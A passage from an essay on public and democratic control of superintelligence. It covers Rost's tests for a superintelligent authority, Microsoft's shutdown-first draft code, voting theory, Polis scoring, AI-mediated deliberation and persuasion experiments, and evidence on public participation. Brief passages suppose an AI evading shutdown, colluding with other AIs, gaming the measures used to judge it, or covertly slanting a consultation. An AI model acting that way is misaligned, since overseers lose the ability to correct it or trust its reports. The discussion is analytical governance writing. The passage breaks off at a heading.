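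Defenders can say this is faithful to everyone because it includes people who live under dictatorships or never vote, and gives the programmers no extra weight. In an election, Fred's mistake would have counted as his choice. If every group could expect fair treatment, none would have much reason to fight for control of the AI.

However, nobody actually makes a choice. Brennan's enlightened preference voting also replaces people's answers with better-informed ones, but it starts from real votes, and other statisticians can repeat the calculation.

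The hardest step is deciding which changes to a person count as improvements. Telling Fred where to find the diamond he wants doesn't change his aims. But centuries of faster thinking might end a believer's faith, and the believer today may not accept the result as their own wish. Yudkowsky answers that the AI should extrapolate people in the way they would want. But the AI also has to predict that wish, so people would need a chance to reject its conclusions to have any real control.

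### Why a superintelligent ruler would be hard to hold to account

Rost's April 2026 paper considers a milder arrangement, in which a superintelligence has authority over one limited field, such as monitoring threats to human survival. People can override it and must regularly renew its mandate, and it is at least trying to do its job. Rost applies six tests, and failing any one is enough to reject the arrangement.

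| Test | Existing institution that Rost compares | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimacy:** can people assess the reasons for its decisions? | A Wisconsin court let judges consult a sentencing program but not obey it | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| **Accountability:** must it explain itself, and can anyone impose penalties? | Central banks answer to legislators | Depends on technical progress |
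| **Corrigibility:** can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators served for six months at most | Depends on technical progress |
| **Non-domination:** can people effectively challenge it? | Courts and governments check the European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| **Subsidiarity:** does it do only what lower levels cannot? | National parliaments can object to draft EU laws | Structural failure that better design might fix |
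| **Resilience:** can everything else carry on if it fails? | Regulators added layers of supervision after the 2008 financial crisis | Structural failure that better design might fix |

A structural failure comes from the gap in ability between the AI and its overseers, so it persists however well engineers build the system.

Rost thinks accountability would break down in a partly structural way, although it isn't among the four structural failures. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still see whether inflation is on target and replace the governor. Each check works when another fails. With a superintelligence, the checks all depend on people's ability to judge its work for themselves. Three checks that each catch 70% of bad decisions together miss only 2.7% if they fail independently, but 30% if they all fail on the same decisions.

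People could try to judge the AI by its record, as Joseph Raz's theory of authority allows. But if it claimed to have prevented ten pandemics, they might be unable to tell whether any would have happened otherwise. It could also influence the measures they used to judge it.

One objection is that Rost's tests come from democratic theory, so a superintelligent ruler was bound to fail them. Rost replies that the tests are not rigged, because existing institutions get mixed results on them. This is a fair answer, but the verdict on legitimacy still depends on the assumption that people could not follow the AI's reasoning even with full access to it. Rost accepts that this failure would become a technical problem if better tools could make the reasoning understandable. People can also use a simple program to check some results they could never have produced, such as a long mathematical proof,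 but few political decisions come with a proof. Several AIs that checked one another might improve resilience and reduce domination, but people would still need to know whether the AIs were colluding.

Altman and Brockman similarly write that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

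### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft takes nearly the opposite view to supporters of handing control to AI. Its September 2026 draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

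Under this code, an AI would have to stop when people told it to, even if it believed they would later thank it for continuing. People could then correct the AI's mistakes, but they would sometimes stop it when it was right. A superintelligence capable of evading shutdown would also have to choose not to, and Rost notes that nobody has demonstrated a way to ensure this.

"Human control" also does not specify which humans are in control. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would serve a dictator as readily as a parliament, and supporters of handing control to AI can reasonably argue that a benevolent AI would be better than a tyrant with an obedient AI. Microsoft's rule therefore needs outside limits on whoever gives the orders, including Microsoft.

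## Whether many people's views can be combined fairly, with or without AI

Public control of AI requires combining many different opinions into one decision. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of this problem, shows that even an honest count of everyone's views may give no clear answer.

### A majority that contradicts itself

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet noticed that majority preferences can form a cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Suppose a country has three groups of equal size, and each ranks three policies on superintelligence: stop, slow down or race.

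| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Stop | Slow | Race |
| Moderate | Slow | Race | Stop |
| Competitive | Race | Stop | Slow |

Each ranking makes sense. The moderates want careful progress, but would rather race than lose the benefits. The competitive group would rather nobody built superintelligence than slow down and let a rival build it first. Yet stopping beats slowing down, slowing down beats racing, and racing beats stopping, each by two to one. Whichever policy the country adopts, two thirds of its people would prefer the same alternative.

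Whoever arranges the votes can then choose the winner:

| First vote | Second vote | Policy adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Slow beats race | Stop beats slow | Stop |
| Stop beats slow | Race beats stop | Race |
| Race beats stop | Slow beats race | Slow |

If each voter were equally likely to hold any possible ranking, a large electorate choosing among three options would produce a cycle about 9% of the time. Real opinions usually have more structure. If everyone sees slow as a compromise between stop and race, nobody will rank it last, and a cycle is impossible. In the example, only the competitive group ranks it last. If that group preferred slow to stop, slow would beat both alternatives.

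Discussion seems to help with this. In a 2013 study of Deliberative Polls, Christian List, James Fishkin and two colleagues found that people's rankings fitted a shared line of this kind better after they had talked, especially on subjects that had received little public attention. This is a good reason for people to deliberate about superintelligence before they vote on it.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

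In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a cleverer voting rule could avoid the problem. He wanted a rule that turns people's rankings into a collective ranking and meets four conditions:

- It gives a consistent ranking, without cycles, whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put a third.
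- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four conditions when there are three or more options. Majority votes between pairs of options fail the first condition, as the cycle shows. A points system, with two points for a first choice and one for a second, always gives a ranking but fails the third condition, because people can change the order of "stop" and "slow" just by moving "race" up or down their lists.

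A majority vote between two options meets all four of Arrow's conditions, although someone has to decide which two go on the ballot. Rules can also work well when opinions fit certain patterns, or when people rate options instead of only ranking them. Some rules also break Arrow's conditions much less often than others. But with three or more options, even a superintelligence could not find a rule that meets all four conditions using only people's rankings, because Arrow's theorem proves that no such rule exists.

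Many decisions about AI don't require a collective ranking at all. Bachmann and colleagues match the stages of AI development to different voting problems:

| Decision | What people choose | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to allow a use of AI | The tests a system must pass | Elect a set of winners, so that each affected group gets some of the tests it wants |
| Whether to allow a use of AI | The pass mark for each test | Take the median answer |
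| Training data | The share of each type of data | Combine people's preferred shares into one mixture |
| Architecture | One design among those that work | Let sufficiently large groups veto designs |
| Model rules | A list of principles | Elect a set of winners |

The median is useful because it limits the reward for exaggeration. Suppose five people each name the highest chance they would accept of a model escaping: 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.5% and the average is about 1.3%. If the last person claims to accept 50%, the average rises to about 10%, but the median stays at 0.5%.

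Electing a set of winners allows proportional results, in which a tenth of the people get roughly a tenth of the principles. The Swiss city of Aarau has used a voting method of this kind to divide money among local projects. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, report that fairer voting methods there and elsewhere produced more winning projects and represented more voters. Rules for an AI model are harder to divide than a budget because two principles may contradict each other.

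Bachmann and colleagues also propose testing a finished AI system by counting how often it breaks simple standards. For example, nobody should get a worse answer by stating their preferences than by keeping quiet, and the system should not give an answer if everyone prefers another answer it could have given. Researchers still have to develop the benchmarks for this.

### How Polis ranks statements

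On Polis, the website Americans used to vote on principles for Anthropic's model, participants vote on statements rather than rank them. The software places people who vote alike near each other on a map, divides the map into groups, and searches for statements that all the groups support.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees, and then it multiplies the estimates together:

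Score = product over all groups of (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added numbers stop a few early votes from counting too heavily. If a group has cast only one vote on a statement, and it is in favour, the statement scores 2/3 for that group instead of 1. A statement with no votes from the group scores 1/2.

Suppose 1,000 people fall into groups of 900 and 100, and everyone votes on two statements:

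| | Agree in group of 900 | Agree in group of 100 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 810 (90%) | 20 (20%) | 83% | 811/902 × 21/102 ≈ 0.19 |
| Statement B | 585 (65%) | 65 (65%) | 65% | 586/902 × 66/102 ≈ 0.42 |

Statement B wins easily, although 180 more people agree with A. The Computational Democracy Project deliberately lets even one small, united group keep a statement from scoring highly, so that large groups cannot get their way by numbers alone.

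Whether this is fair depends on who is in the small group. If its members are disabled people and statement A would make models harder for them to use, the formula protects them from a majority with little at stake. But they could also be employees of AI companies, and statement A could require a licence to train more powerful models. The formula would then give the people facing regulation something close to a veto. If one more person in the small group agreed with A, its score would rise about 39 times as much as if one more person in the large group did.

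A veto also favours whatever happens when people cannot agree. At present, that means companies keep deciding whether to build superintelligence. Polis therefore seems better suited to finding principles for a chatbot that everyone uses than to deciding whether to build its successor. It could still help draft the options for a vote on that question.

Polis also gives high scores to statements that are hard to object to. Huang and colleagues report an average score of 0.64 in the Anthropic experiment, which is what a statement gets if about 80% of each of two groups agree with it. A consultation on superintelligence could produce a long list of statements that nearly everyone can agree with, such as that AI should be respectful, and leave out the disagreement that matters.

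### How much depends on the groups

The formula can score uneven support higher than even support. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statement that 60% of people approve, in a population split into groups of 70% and 30%. If 60% of each group approves, the score is about 0.36. If everyone in the small group approves but only 43% of the large group does, total support is still 60% but the score rises to about 0.43. A statement that most of the larger group did not approve would therefore rank above one that most of both groups approved. Remesh, a similar platform that the UN has used in Libya, uses the lowest approval rate in any group as the score, which avoids this result but ignores any extra support in other groups.

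How the software groups people can matter even more. Blair and colleagues applied Polis's method to votes on the 2007 French presidential candidates, in which people could approve several candidates. François Bayrou, a centrist with broad support, came 11th out of 12, while Arlette Laguiller, a far-left candidate with much more concentrated support, came first.

Missing votes make the problem worse. In a typical Polis conversation, people cast only about 15% of the possible votes. When Blair and colleagues hid most of the French votes in a way that imitated Polis, the resulting ranking of statements sometimes ran opposite to the ranking from the full data. To score a statement, they suggest splitting people by whether they approve each of the other statements, one at a time, and averaging the statement's scores across all the splits. This method was much more stable in their tests.

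People also make important choices before and during the vote. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 real Polis conversations, each with at least 100 participants. Polis reports between two and five groups, so it divides participants even where they broadly agree. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, the result matched Polis's in only 70 of 112 conversations. The results differ because Polis updates its groups as votes come in, starting each update from the previous one.

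Organisers wrote a median of 23 opening statements. Across the conversations, they rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted, although the share was lower in a typical conversation. The software also chooses which statement each person sees next. After ten votes each, a statement everyone supported is meant to get 121 times the priority of one everyone opposed, if both divide the groups equally. From March 2025 to July 2026, a programming error removed these priorities, so the software chose statements quite differently.

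This shows that publishing the votes is not enough, because outsiders also need a record of what the organisers rejected, when, and what the software showed to whom. It does not show that anyone has rigged a Polis conversation. Organisers can also compare methods. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory than by one from Polis.

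### AI as a mediator

Polis can rank only what people have written, while a language model can draft a new statement that more of them might accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this with the "Habermas Machine", named after Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It worked in small groups:

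1. Each person privately wrote an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combined the predictions and picked the drafts to show people.
4. People ranked these drafts and criticised the winner.
5. The model wrote new versions that took account of the criticism, and people chose again.

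More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views moved closer together. The revised statements gave weight to dissenting criticism while still reflecting the majority's position. The researchers got similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

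A 56% preference is a modest advantage, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. People may also like a well-written statement that leaves the hardest question open. Arrow's theorem also applies to the machine. Its voting rule, the Schulze method, resolves cycles consistently, but adding a new draft can still change how two existing drafts rank against each other.

AI can also help with the conversation itself. In a 2023 experiment, Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired Americans who disagreed about gun control and had a chatbot suggest more polite or understanding ways to phrase their messages. People could ignore the suggestions. The conversations improved, particularly for the partners of those who received help, and the suggestions didn't shift anyone's views on guns.

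Summaries of large consultations carry more risk. The city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land, which a city government could hardly have done by hand. But Weinberg (2026) warns in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that AI summaries tend to smooth over disagreements and lose uncommon views. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary might fold them into a general category or drop them.

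As one remedy, Sara Fish and colleagues proposed in *Generative Social Choice* (2023) that a language model write several statements instead of one, so that each sufficiently large group gets a statement that represents it. With five statements, a group must include about a fifth of the participants to be guaranteed one. The 200 people in Weinberg's example make up only 2%, so guaranteeing them a statement would require about 50 statements. A separate record of minority views would probably be more practical.

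### Whose values does the mediator have?

A mediator that predicts people's reactions needs to understand people from different cultures about equally well. In early tests, language models did not. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared a model's answers with international surveys, including the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and trust. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking it to answer as someone from another country brought its answers closer to that country's, but sometimes produced stereotypes. In the same year, *Which Humans?*, by Atari, Xue and colleagues, found that the more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's.

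Companies have replaced those models several times, so the exact gaps are out of date, but the test is still worth repeating for any model that would help run a global consultation. A model whose answers match average opinion could still be a poor mediator if it wrote more persuasively for one side than for the other.

### Could the AI, or its owner, steer the result?

A company that wanted a particular result could have its chatbot persuade people while consulting them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in text conversations about British policies. The models changed people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the subjects, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. The models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points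 and raised more than three times as much for charity.

The advantage seems to come from how much the model says. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People were also very poor at noticing false claims. The effect fell from 12.9 points at first to 1.9 points after five to ten months, but a consultation records opinions straight away, before the effect would fade.

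Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven they tested, so the choice of model could affect how much a biased consultation changed people's views.

Hidden persuasion in everyday use appears much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for ordinary tasks. For some, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this moved support for a specific payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

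One reason for the difference is that people in the covert group heard little of the argument. Four in ten never heard it, even after the researchers added prompts about the economy, and the rest usually got a brief remark instead of a sustained case. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one.

This is reassuring about everyday chatbots, but less so about the mass consultation that would begin Landemore's three-tier plan, because everyone in it would be discussing AI. In a smaller experiment closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion about five times as far as the eight weeks of covert persuasion had, and part of the effect remained three weeks later. A company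 that profits from AI could give its consultation chatbot similar instructions, and a model with aims of its own might slant the discussion without being told to.

### Which safeguards researchers have tested

Telling people that a message comes from AI does not seem to make it less persuasive. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which policy messages moved opinion by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels.

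Limiting the chatbot's speed and message length works better. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, these limits cut the effect by 4.2 points, but the restricted model still moved people by nearly 10 points. Reed Orchinik and David Rand reported in 2026 that a short lesson in AI literacy gives some protection against political persuasion.

Other safeguards are still proposals. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could repeatedly send a chatbot the same questions and look for changes in its answers, since it can persuade people only through what it says. Weinberg wants participants to be able to see and correct how the software classified their comments. Weinberg also argues that public bodies should refuse to use a summarising tool unless independent tests show that it preserves dissent as well as human summarisers do.

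A consultation on superintelligence could also check for steering by randomly assigning people to models from different companies or to human interviewers. If people who talked to one company's model were noticeably more supportive of that company's plans than other participants, the organisers would have good evidence of steering. The check would miss a bias shared by all the companies, unless the human interviews revealed it.

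### The case for lasting groups

*AI and Democratic Publics* argues that this line of work on AI and democracy relies too heavily on sortition and deliberation, and treats citizens as separate, disinterested people whose opinions need combining. In practice, people form many of their political views in families, churches, unions and parties. They have interests to defend, and they compromise partly because they will have to deal with the same opponents again. Losers in a democracy accept defeat because they have a reasonable chance of winning later.

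The essay's example is the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate about its algorithm, but patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of fairness, won a place in it. They all took about ten years to reach a compromise that most could accept. Software might have found popular wording much sooner, but the participants would not have learned to work together or had the same reasons to support the result.

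This is a convincing objection to treating a Polis report or an AI summary as the public's decision. It is less helpful if superintelligence is only a few years away, because a compromise may not have ten years to develop. Superintelligence might also leave the losers with no later chance to win. Organised groups do not represent everyone equally, since AI companies can pay for a permanent lobby while many people whose jobs are at risk have no union.

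Organised groups such as unions, churches, patients' groups and companies could still take part in a faster process. Each could write some of the opening statements, watch how the software sorts the answers, and publish objections to the draft.

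## Whether public input has improved decisions about technology

A fair way of combining people's views can still produce a bad decision. For example, a citizens' assembly could give everyone an equal say and still set a safety limit that is too loose. The case for public input is therefore stronger if decisions made with it have turned out better than those made without it.

A decision can be better in several ways. It may produce better results, such as a cleaner river or cheaper electricity. Officials may use more of the relevant evidence, or share the burdens and benefits more fairly. People may also be more willing to accept the decision, which is the easiest improvement to achieve and the least informative. The National Academies' *The Effects of Public Participation* (2008) describes an experiment in which Joseph Árvai told 378 people about NASA's decision to use a nuclear generator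 in space. Everyone received the same information on risks and benefits, but some read that experts had planned the mission and others read that public participation had counted equally with expertise. The second group supported the decision significantly more, although the generator was equally safe in both versions and the two groups ranked its risks similarly.

### Why cause is hard to show

Authorities choose when to consult the public, and those that consult may differ from those that don't. Suppose 200 authorities each make one decision about pollution, and participation has no effect at all:

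| | Protective decisions with participation | Protective decisions without participation |
|---|---|---|
| Authority wants strong protection | 60 of 80 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Authority has other priorities | 5 of 20 (25%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| All authorities | 65 of 100 (65%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |

Authorities that already wanted strong protection consulted people more often, which is the only reason participation seems to raise the share of protective decisions by 30 percentage points. The same could easily happen with AI if the more cautious companies are the ones that ask the public for advice.

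Researchers also have to decide who judges whether public input improved a decision. They often rely on the organisers or the participants, who have given much of their time and want to believe it was worthwhile. Even an impartial judge has to guess what the authority would have done without the public's input.

### What 239 American cases showed

Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford of Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, went through more than 1,800 case studies and kept 239. All were American environmental decisions made since 1970 with some public involvement. Researchers scored each case as low, medium or high on over 100 features. Beierle and Cayford (2001), in *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation*, give the results for five goals:

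| Goal | Cases with enough information | Share that scored high |
|---|---|---|
| Educating the participants | 117 | 77% |
| Improving the quality of the decision | 172 | 68% |
| Resolving conflict | 165 | 61% |
| Bringing public values into the decision | 195 | 58% |
| Building trust in the authority | 86 | 45% |

The figure for quality is less impressive than it looks. Beierle (2000), in *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions*, explains that a case could score high if participants had added information or an original idea, on the assumption that some input was better than none. Of the 172 cases, 72 were scored on a single criterion. Only 18 could be scored for cost-effectiveness, and half of those were more cost-effective than the likely alternative. In the best of these, the US Department of Energy credited a citizens' task force at Fernald, a former nuclear weapons plant in Ohio,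 with a clean-up plan that saved over $2 billion.

Beierle also checked whether authors had written up only successes. Of the cases whose author had a stake in the process or had picked the case to make a point, 73% scored high on quality, compared with 68% of the rest. The difference is small enough to be chance, so this kind of bias probably doesn't explain the good results, though the check can't detect failures that nobody wrote about.

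The more intensive processes did much better. According to the National Academies' account of Beierle and Cayford's 2002 book, *Democracy in Practice*, fewer than a quarter of the processes based on public meetings were highly successful, compared with over 90% of negotiations and mediations. In the book, Beierle and Cayford call the intensive processes "problem-solving."

However, small groups sometimes agreed because the people who would have objected were absent. In 36% of the 73 negotiated or consensus-based cases that resolved a conflict, the group had excluded someone, lost its dissenters or avoided a difficult issue. In the early 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency brought businesses and campaign groups together to write rules on cleaner petrol. Their creative compromise was arguably cheaper than the agency's own rules would have been. But nobody had consulted drivers, who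 had to pay for it, and at a hearing in Milwaukee they were furious. An agreement on AI between the leading companies and a few campaign groups could fail in the same way.

### The National Research Council's review

In 2008 a panel of the US National Research Council published a review of public participation in environmental decisions. It concluded that decisions were better on average when the public took part, and that making a decision more acceptable did not usually make it worse. It also found that a badly run process could produce worse results than having less participation. The panel warned that people who study participation tend to favour it, and may be harder on studies with negative findings.

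Some of the evidence on public input comes from comparing similar decisions. In one comparison, Laura Langbein surveyed 152 people who had taken part in 14 sets of federal environmental rules. The agency had negotiated eight of these with the affected groups and used the ordinary procedure for the other six. Participants rated the negotiated rules higher on 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the science. But opponents challenged the negotiated rules in court just as often.

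Another study compared 20 American estuaries in a federal programme of participatory planning with ten outside it. People in the programme reported more trust and fairness, and thought their policies worked better, but they cooperated less on a measure of their behaviour. This may be because the programme took on the most troubled estuaries, or because it changed what people said more than how they behaved.

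In both comparisons, participation showed an advantage in people's opinions but not in their behaviour. This is a reason for caution about any consultation on AI that mainly reports how satisfied its participants were.

The amount of time also seemed to matter. Judith Bradbury spent six years following citizens' advisory boards at eight contaminated weapons sites. The two boards that met for two days every other month did well on every measure. Four boards with a similar structure met for only three or four hours a month and were about average. The two with neither the structure nor the time did worst. The first tier of Landemore's plan, a chatbot conversation lasting a few minutes, would give participants far less time than any of these boards had.

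### The analysis of 305 cases

A German research group tried to measure the quality of decisions without relying on anyone's satisfaction with them. In *The Environmental Performance of Participatory and Collaborative Governance*, Newig, Challies and colleagues first set out how participation might help or harm the environment. The group then collected 305 cases from 22 Western democracies, and three people independently scored each case on how much the final plan, permit or agreement protected the environment. They also scored participation by how intensively people communicated, how much power they had over the decision, and how many of the affected groups took part.

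The researchers also scored what the authority in charge had wanted from the start, so they could deal with the problem in the table of 200 authorities. In *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?*, Jager, Challies and colleagues (2019) reported that participation went with stronger protection, but that most of the connection disappeared once they allowed for the authority's own goals. In the group's final analysis, however, which Jens Newig and colleagues published in 2023, all three features of participation still made a difference after the same adjustment, although intensive communication helped only with conservation and not with protecting people's health.

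The two analyses used nearly the same cases, so the change probably comes from the statistical methods, and the average effect of participation remains uncertain. The most dependable finding, which appeared in both analyses, is that decisions were more protective when participants had real influence over them. Influence and intensive discussion usually went together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Still, the finding suggests that companies shouldn't expect much improvement from the advisory consultations they have held so far.

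Participants' own views also mattered a great deal. Groups that cared more about the environment made greener decisions, which is easy to forget when choosing who takes part. The study also treats stronger environmental protection as better, which some people, such as factory owners, might dispute. The equivalent for AI would be to count every stricter safety rule as an improvement, when part of the dispute is over how strict the rules should be.

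Newer reviews have not settled whether public input improves decisions about technology. *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics* (2025) examined 121 articles on citizens' assemblies and similar bodies dealing with climate and energy. It found gaps in the research on whether these bodies affect justice, accountability, expertise and the way people think.

### How far these cases resemble AI

More than 80% of Beierle's cases concerned a single place, such as a polluted site or a park. Local people often know things about a place that officials don't. On the Buffalo River in New York State, for example, a citizens' committee pushed for better data on water quality and helped produce it. The public has no comparable knowledge of how a superintelligence might escape control, because nobody has experience with one. People do know how AI is changing their own work and their children's schooling,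 which is useful for writing model rules.

Most participants in these cases were not typical members of the public either. Participants had little technical or specialist knowledge in only about 15% of the cases for which this information was available. Many participants in the other cases represented organised groups or had years of experience with the issue. The reviews are therefore better evidence for letting unions, patients' groups and campaigners negotiate than for choosing participants by lottery.

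Participants also changed the question under discussion, and this could carry over to AI more easily. In the 1970s, a mediator brought together the two sides in a dispute over damming the Snoqualmie River in Washington State. They stopped arguing about whether to build the dam and asked how to control floods while keeping the valley's farms and open land. A public body considering whether to allow superintelligence might similarly ask which benefits people want from it and whether less powerful AI could provide them.

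### Texas: what customers would pay for

Three decisions about technology are closer to AI than a river clean-up is, and in each the organisers sought out ordinary people. Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies held Deliberative Polls, the method Meta later used for its forums. They did so because the state required them to consult customers about future supplies. Each poll brought together a random sample of one company's customers for a weekend.

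The companies could calculate the cost of a wind farm, but they didn't know how much more their customers would pay for cleaner power. On average across the eight polls, the share of participants willing to pay extra each month rose from 52% to 84% for renewable energy and from 43% to 73% for energy conservation. Many had initially preferred renewable energy, but after hearing about its cost and unreliability, they put efficiency first and asked for a mixture of sources.

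The companies added wind power to their plans, and in 1999 a state law required 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity within ten years. By 2006 Texas had more wind power than any other state. The polls probably helped by giving companies and regulators evidence that customers would accept the cost. But Texas also had strong winds, federal subsidies and developers who lobbied hard, and the requirement was part of a larger deal to open the electricity market to competition.

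Telling a researcher that you would pay more is also easier than paying. When American power companies offered customers a greener supply at a higher price, usually only one or two in a hundred signed up. The Texans who said they would pay more may still have been sincere, because someone may be happy to pay if everyone else does but see little point in paying alone. Unlike a market, a public vote lets people express that preference.

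### NASA: which asteroid mission to fly

In November 2014 NASA had to choose whether a mission to bring asteroid material into orbit around the Moon would capture a small asteroid whole or pick up a boulder from a larger one. A network of universities and museums called ECAST held day-long forums in Phoenix and Boston, where just under 200 people discussed the choice and other questions about asteroids and Mars.

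Most participants preferred the boulder because they thought it would teach NASA more about deflecting dangerous asteroids and travelling to Mars. NASA chose it the following March for similar reasons, although it would cost about $100 million more. Engineers had already identified those advantages, so the public's contribution was to show how much people valued them. We can't tell whether the choice was right, because NASA cancelled the mission in 2017.

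### Britain: babies with DNA from three people

Mitochondria produce most of a cell's energy and carry 37 genes of their own. Faults in those genes can cause fatal diseases, which mothers pass on to their children. Doctors in Newcastle wanted to prevent this by using healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg, but British law did not allow it. Girls born this way could pass the donor's mitochondria on to their own children, so a mistake could affect later generations.

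In 2012 Britain's fertility regulator ran several consultations at once. It held workshops in Newcastle, Cardiff and London, with about 30 people meeting twice in each city, and surveyed nearly 1,000 people. It also held open meetings and a patients' focus group, and published a questionnaire that anyone could answer. Separate scientific panels studied whether the technique was safe.

The regulator told ministers that there was broad support for the treatment, provided it was strictly regulated. Critics objected that most of the roughly 1,800 respondents to the open questionnaire opposed it. The regulator had reason to give the questionnaire less weight, because people with strong views are the most likely to respond. But its conclusion depended heavily on which method of consultation it counted, and if it had run only the questionnaire, it would have reported that the public was opposed.

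The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent panel, had already concluded that the treatment would be ethical if it proved safe enough, and that the donor would not be a third parent. The workshops showed that people with no stake in the matter could reach a similar view after hearing about the science, but they don't seem to have found an ethical problem that experts had overlooked. Parliament approved the treatment in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128 in the Commons, and the regulator has to license each case. By July 2025 doctors had reported eight births from the treatment.

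Of the three decisions, this is the most useful comparison for superintelligence. It involved a permanent change, and separate bodies were responsible for safety, public acceptability and legal authority. But Britain could begin with a few families and stop if anything went wrong, and it is not clear that anyone could introduce superintelligence on such a small scale.

### What deliberation does to people's views

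Researchers can run controlled experiments on deliberation more easily than on whole decisions. In one experiment, Thomas Dietz and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to plant trees that absorb carbon. They randomly assigned some people to answer a survey directly and others to discuss the subject in small groups first. Those who discussed it considered more issues, and their answers depended less on their general outlook. Discussion did not change the average amount people would pay, so deliberation can improve people's reasons without altering the result.

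Larger experiments have found bigger changes. In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend, and surveyed a control group at the same times. Support among Republicans for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%, and support among Democrats for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Members of the two parties also came to dislike each other less.

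Participants in Deliberative Polls usually learn a good deal, and the National Research Council's review found that those who learned most changed their minds most. But the knowledge tests mostly cover facts in the briefing materials, so they can't detect anything the organisers left out.

Some effects seem to last longer than others. A year after the Dallas weekend, the participants were still more engaged in politics than the control group, and they had voted differently. Van der Does and Jacquet (2021), in *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, reviewed 60 studies of whether such events have lasting effects on participants or any effect on outsiders, and judged the evidence for most of these effects tentative. There is therefore little evidence that an assembly on AI would educate a whole country.

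### Polarisation and confident speakers

Discussion can also make people more extreme. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. They put people from the same city in small groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterward, the Boulder groups were more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative, and people within each group disagreed less.

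These groups had no facilitator, no balanced briefing and hardly anyone from the other side. Changing those conditions seems to change the result. In a Finnish experiment on immigration, Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues gave groups balanced information, a facilitator and rules for discussion, and found that even like-minded groups did not become more extreme. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and two colleagues examined 21 Deliberative Polls, covering 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue. They found that groups did not regularly become more extreme or move towards the views of their richer, better educated or male members. Fishkin invented the method, so an independent team should repeat the analysis, but the sample is large and the result fits the Finnish one.

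Domination can also affect who speaks, because people can keep their own views and still not be heard. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker randomly varied the number of women in 94 groups of five and whether the group decided by majority or unanimously. Under majority rule, women who were outnumbered spoke much less than men. The gap disappeared when women were a large majority, or when they were few but the group had to decide unanimously. An assembly with equal numbers of men and women could therefore still contain small groups in which the women say little, unless the organisers plan to prevent this.

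### Deliberation about AI

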